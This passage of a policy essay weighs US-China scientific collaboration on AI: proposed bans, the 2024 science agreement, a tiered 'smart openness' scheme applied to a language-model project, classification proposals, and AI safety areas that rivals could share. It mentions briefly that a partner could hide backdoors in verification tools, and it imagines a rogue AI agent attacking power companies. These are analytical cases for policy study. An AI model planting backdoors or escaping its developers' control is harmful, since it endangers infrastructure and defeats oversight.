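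But if working side by side teaches a Harbin engineer things he could not have read, it probably teaches his American colleague such things too. The more the committee relies on this argument, the more it has to admit that a ban would reduce American visibility into Chinese research. When one country is far ahead in a field, the other loses more from a ban. In AI, AlShebli and colleagues' citation data suggest that the benefits of cooperation had roughly evened out by 2018.

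In *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, Cole Donovan (2026) objects that refusing a grant protects the government's money but doesn't stop the researcher from taking the idea to another funder, possibly a foreign one. Donovan used to run research security policy at the White House science office. One of his examples is Erdal Arıkan, a Turkish engineer who went home after finding too little American support for long-term mathematical research. Huawei later used his error-correcting codes in its 5G equipment. Arıkan left because of money, not security rules, so his case shows that researchers can take their ideas abroad, but not that restrictions often cause those ideas to reach foreign militaries.

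Donovan also writes that there are few public examples of shared basic research causing significant harm to national security. Secret examples may exist, but without access to them, nobody outside government can judge whether the restrictions prevent enough harm to justify their drawbacks.

Some bans could also push Americans out of large projects. The SAFE Research Act, which Moolenaar proposed in 2025, would have cut off federal science funding to researchers who collaborate with certain foreign institutions. Donovan points out that China could then remove Americans from an international consortium by having one of its own researchers join. A forty-person project to create a new test for language models could also lose its American members if one researcher moved to a university covered by the act.

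### The science agreement of 2024

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US-China Science and Technology Agreement in January 1979, and the two governments renewed it about every five years. It sets terms for cooperation between government agencies but does not fund research. Agencies have used it to share data on influenza, earthquakes and air pollution. In the 1990s, American and Chinese health officials worked together on a trial in China showing that folic acid prevents serious birth defects.

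The agreement lapsed in August 2024 after two short extensions. On 13 December the governments signed a narrower version, backdated to August and meant to last five years. It covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI. It also adds terms on researchers' safety, sharing data on an equal basis and what happens if one side breaks its promises. A speaker in the Quincy Institute's *Rekindling the U.S. China ST Relationship Challenges and Opportunities* (2024) recalled that the House committee still criticised the renewal because it thought China was benefiting too much.

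The agreement's terms on data could help American scientists see Chinese records on disease or earthquakes that China's data laws might otherwise keep in China. They do not make AI research more visible, because the agreement limits the military risk from AI by excluding AI altogether. The agreement does not govern universities, so it neither permits nor forbids the professor's work with her colleague.

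### One AI project under "smart openness"

Wagner and Simon's "smart openness" scheme of April 2026 is meant to separate risky research from the rest within each field. They ask three questions from the National Academies: what kind of harm could result, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. A field is green, and fully open, if all three risks are low. It is yellow if at least one is elevated, and red if two or more are high or if the consequences would be catastrophic.

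Wagner and Simon place AI provisionally in red, as one of seven fields that experts would have to divide further. The professor's project with her Harbin colleague, on making language models more reliable, would go through roughly these steps:

1. **Field.** As AI, the project starts in red, so without further division it stops here.
2. **Subfield.** Wagner and Simon suggest that theoretical machine learning and language processing could be yellow or green, while autonomous targeting stays red. The project is about language, so it moves on.
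3. **Risks.** More reliable models could help a military command system, which is a harm. It is fairly likely to reach the army, because Harbin has military AI contracts. The consequences are probably small, since many other groups work on the same problem. One risk is clearly elevated, so the project is yellow.
4. **Type of yellow.** For some yellow fields, Wagner and Simon would allow work only with allies, which rules out Harbin. For others, they would have a university's security office examine the partner, the application and the data case by case. They have not said which type would apply to language processing.
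5. **Registration.** If the office approves, the university records the field, the partner and the general subject, but not the details of the research.

Even then, NSF's policy would stop the professor from using her grant, because Harbin is on a restricted-party list. The scheme is voluntary and can't override a funding rule. It would help her only if NSF adopted it, or if she had other funding.

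The third step depends heavily on who does the scoring. Wagner and Simon do not define the difference between "elevated" and "high", so a stricter reviewer could rate both the harm and its likelihood as high and put the project in red. A computer vision project would be even harder to classify, because they describe vision as yellow in one passage and group it with "high-consequence" work in another. They call the scheme a working hypothesis and want panels of specialists to settle such questions.

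If the panels put language research in the case-by-case type of yellow, Americans would keep some visibility into the methods of Chinese university groups. They would learn little about military customers, because the scheme closes the subjects closest to weapons. Wagner and Simon's one proposal aimed directly at visibility is that Americans seek out partners in fields where China leads and bring the knowledge home. They would let researchers petition for this subfield by subfield, so an AI researcher could argue that a particular Chinese group is ahead.

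The register would also show which collaborations exist, information that currently has to come from papers published years later. Wagner and Simon want rules to prevent anyone from using the records for enforcement or surveillance. A private body probably could not guarantee this, because a congressional committee can subpoena its files. Researchers who remember the China Initiative may prefer not to register.

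### Classifying sensitive results

Donovan wants the government to classify the few results that need protection and leave the rest open. Most American agencies that fund universities currently can't classify results themselves. He explains that NSF and the National Institutes of Health have no officials with the authority to classify new information, so they must refer doubtful cases to other agencies. People have told him that they almost never do. He wants the heads of the funding agencies to have that authority.

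Under his proposals, an NSF official would ask whether disclosing the professor's results could reasonably be expected to damage national security in some way the official can describe. This is the legal test for "confidential", the lowest level of classification. The answer is probably no for a general method of reducing errors in language models, so she could keep working with Harbin. If the answer were yes, she would need a clearance and secure rooms, most of her foreign students would have to leave the project, and she could not publish the sensitive parts. Many universities would refuse the grant.

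Donovan quotes an estimate by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, that a research programme costing $1–3 million a year might need about as much again for security. The estimate is based on what the University of Oklahoma spent on buildings and staff. Donovan uses it to argue against extending controls across basic research, but it also applies to the projects he would classify, so his plan is affordable only if officials classify very few. He also wants independent cost-benefit analysis before the government approves any new research-security rule.

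This plan would preserve the most visibility, because Americans could work openly even with the Seven Sons, which Donovan ranks among China's best research institutions. He thinks Americans need such contacts to check intelligence reports, whose writers often lack training in the field. Americans would still see mainly the unclassified work at those universities. If nervous officials classified too much, American research would become less transparent.

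The Duke case is a problem for Donovan's approach. The Air Force paid for the cloak, and the Pentagon already had the power to classify it. The Pentagon left the work open, presumably because a device that hid small objects from microwaves looked like basic physics. Giving NSF the same power would not help its officials foresee which discoveries will matter to an army ten years later.

### AI safety research that rivals could share

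American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI safety. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, although Americans wrote most of their papers on the subject without foreign co-authors.

Joint research on AI safety can still carry risks. Training a model with human feedback, for instance, can improve its behavior but also makes it more useful. The professor's project has the same problem, since a more reliable model is safer for a hospital and more valuable to an army. Bucknall and colleagues therefore examine four areas of research, considering whether joint work in each could advance AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal other secrets or give a partner the chance to do damage. The last column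 below adds what each kind of work would probably let outsiders see.

| Area | Example | Main dangers | Likely gain in visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing a training run used | Reveals details of chips or data-centre security; a partner may hide a backdoor | Whether a particular claim is true |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Governments may bend standards to favour their own companies | Stated safety practices |
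| Infrastructure | Sharing computers for safety experiments | A partner may use them to build stronger AI, or tamper with them | How partners run experiments |
| Evaluations | Developing tests for dangerous abilities | Ways of getting the best from a model also improve it | What models can do |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are better suited to cooperation between rivals than the other two areas, though they don't advise against cooperating on those. Evaluations are risky partly because a technique used in testing can later be built into a product. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" improved its answers, and developers later built the instruction into some of their models. Tests for hacking or weapons knowledge can also reveal what a government considers dangerous. Joint tests for false or biased answers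 carry much less risk.

Protocols are safe mainly because they contain what both sides already know, so an outsider learns little from them. Verification is more promising. An inspector trying to find out what data a company used to train its model may learn a great deal that the company wants to hide, but checking whether the company used the particular dataset it named requires only a yes or no answer. The Open Skies Treaty applied the same idea to military flights over other countries by allowing only approved cameras with a fixed resolution.

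The seismic stations of 1986 worked in a similar way and helped support nuclear agreements. Verification could also support AI agreements, but the methods are immature. Bucknall and colleagues write that mathematical proofs of a system's behaviour do not yet work for language models, and that meters for computing power would have to withstand physical tampering. They suggest guarding against hidden backdoors by developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

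These areas also need companies or governments as partners, because only they can let inspectors attach a meter to a data centre. University groups can help to design the meter, but American restrictions hinder that work, since NSF's policy has no evident exception for safety research with a listed university.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. After another summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

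Little is publicly known about how either one works, including who answers for each side, what counts as an incident and whether anyone has used the channel. When Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement after the talks included that agreement.

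An incident channel could help governments find out what happened. If an AI agent running on servers in China started attacking American power companies, American officials would want to know whether the Chinese government had sent it, a criminal had sent it, or a company had lost control of it. A quick and believable answer could prevent retaliation against the wrong party. The answer would not need to include how the agent's developers had trained it, so the military risk is low.

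A communication channel between governments is useful only if both sides respond. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and Beijing declined. An agreed definition of an AI incident, one of the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues recommend, would at least make it harder for either government to claim that a question fell outside the channel's purpose.

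Of these designs, only the dialogue would let Americans ask Chinese officials about their government's plans for AI. Scientists who know Chinese laboratories could help judge the answers, which is one reason to keep some academic contact even if officials conduct the dialogue.

### Where informed people disagree

In November 2026 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?*, in which experts disagree about whether the United States should be more open or more closed to China in science. Many people in the wider debate want neither full openness nor a complete break. Anna Puglisi, a former American counterintelligence official, told a National Academies meeting that she did not want to cut off all collaboration. But she rejected the common view that Americans need China's help with problems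 such as climate change, and wanted any joint work to be transparent and reciprocal.

The disagreement is partly about facts. Simon and Wagner think that China now leads in so much of science that isolation hurts the United States, whereas Moolenaar speaks mainly of American discoveries that need protection. Both can be right in different fields. In AI the answer probably varies by subfield, which favours a scheme that distinguishes between them.

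They also disagree about the criteria for judging a project. The House committee judges it by the partner, Wagner and Simon mainly by the field, and Donovan by the information involved. The committee would reject a project on grammar at Harbin, Donovan would allow it, and Wagner and Simon would send it to a panel. Judging by the partner is by far the easiest approach for a university to administer, but it also closes off the institutions that Americans who worry about Chinese military research would most like to understand.

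Coplin, a scholar whom ABC News quoted on the 2024 report, agreed that federal money should not advance China's military but warned against "over-securitization". She thought the loss of personal contact was already harming relations between the United States and China. The committee gives this harm little weight, perhaps because nobody can measure it.

An agency could turn Puglisi's demand for reciprocity into a transparency rule by approving a joint AI project only if the Chinese partner shared its code, training records and failed experiments on the same terms as the American one. Wagner and Simon list checks on reciprocity among the conditions for yellow research, but they don't say what a partner would have to provide. *Fox in the Henhouse* criticizes China for restricting foreign access to its main academic database while using open research abroad, so the committee might favor such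 a rule in principle, though it would still object to Harbin.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai also called for continuous dialogue and clearly defined boundaries between security and development, according to *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?* (Chen, 2026). The article appeared in July, the same month the Pentagon put Fudan on its blacklist.
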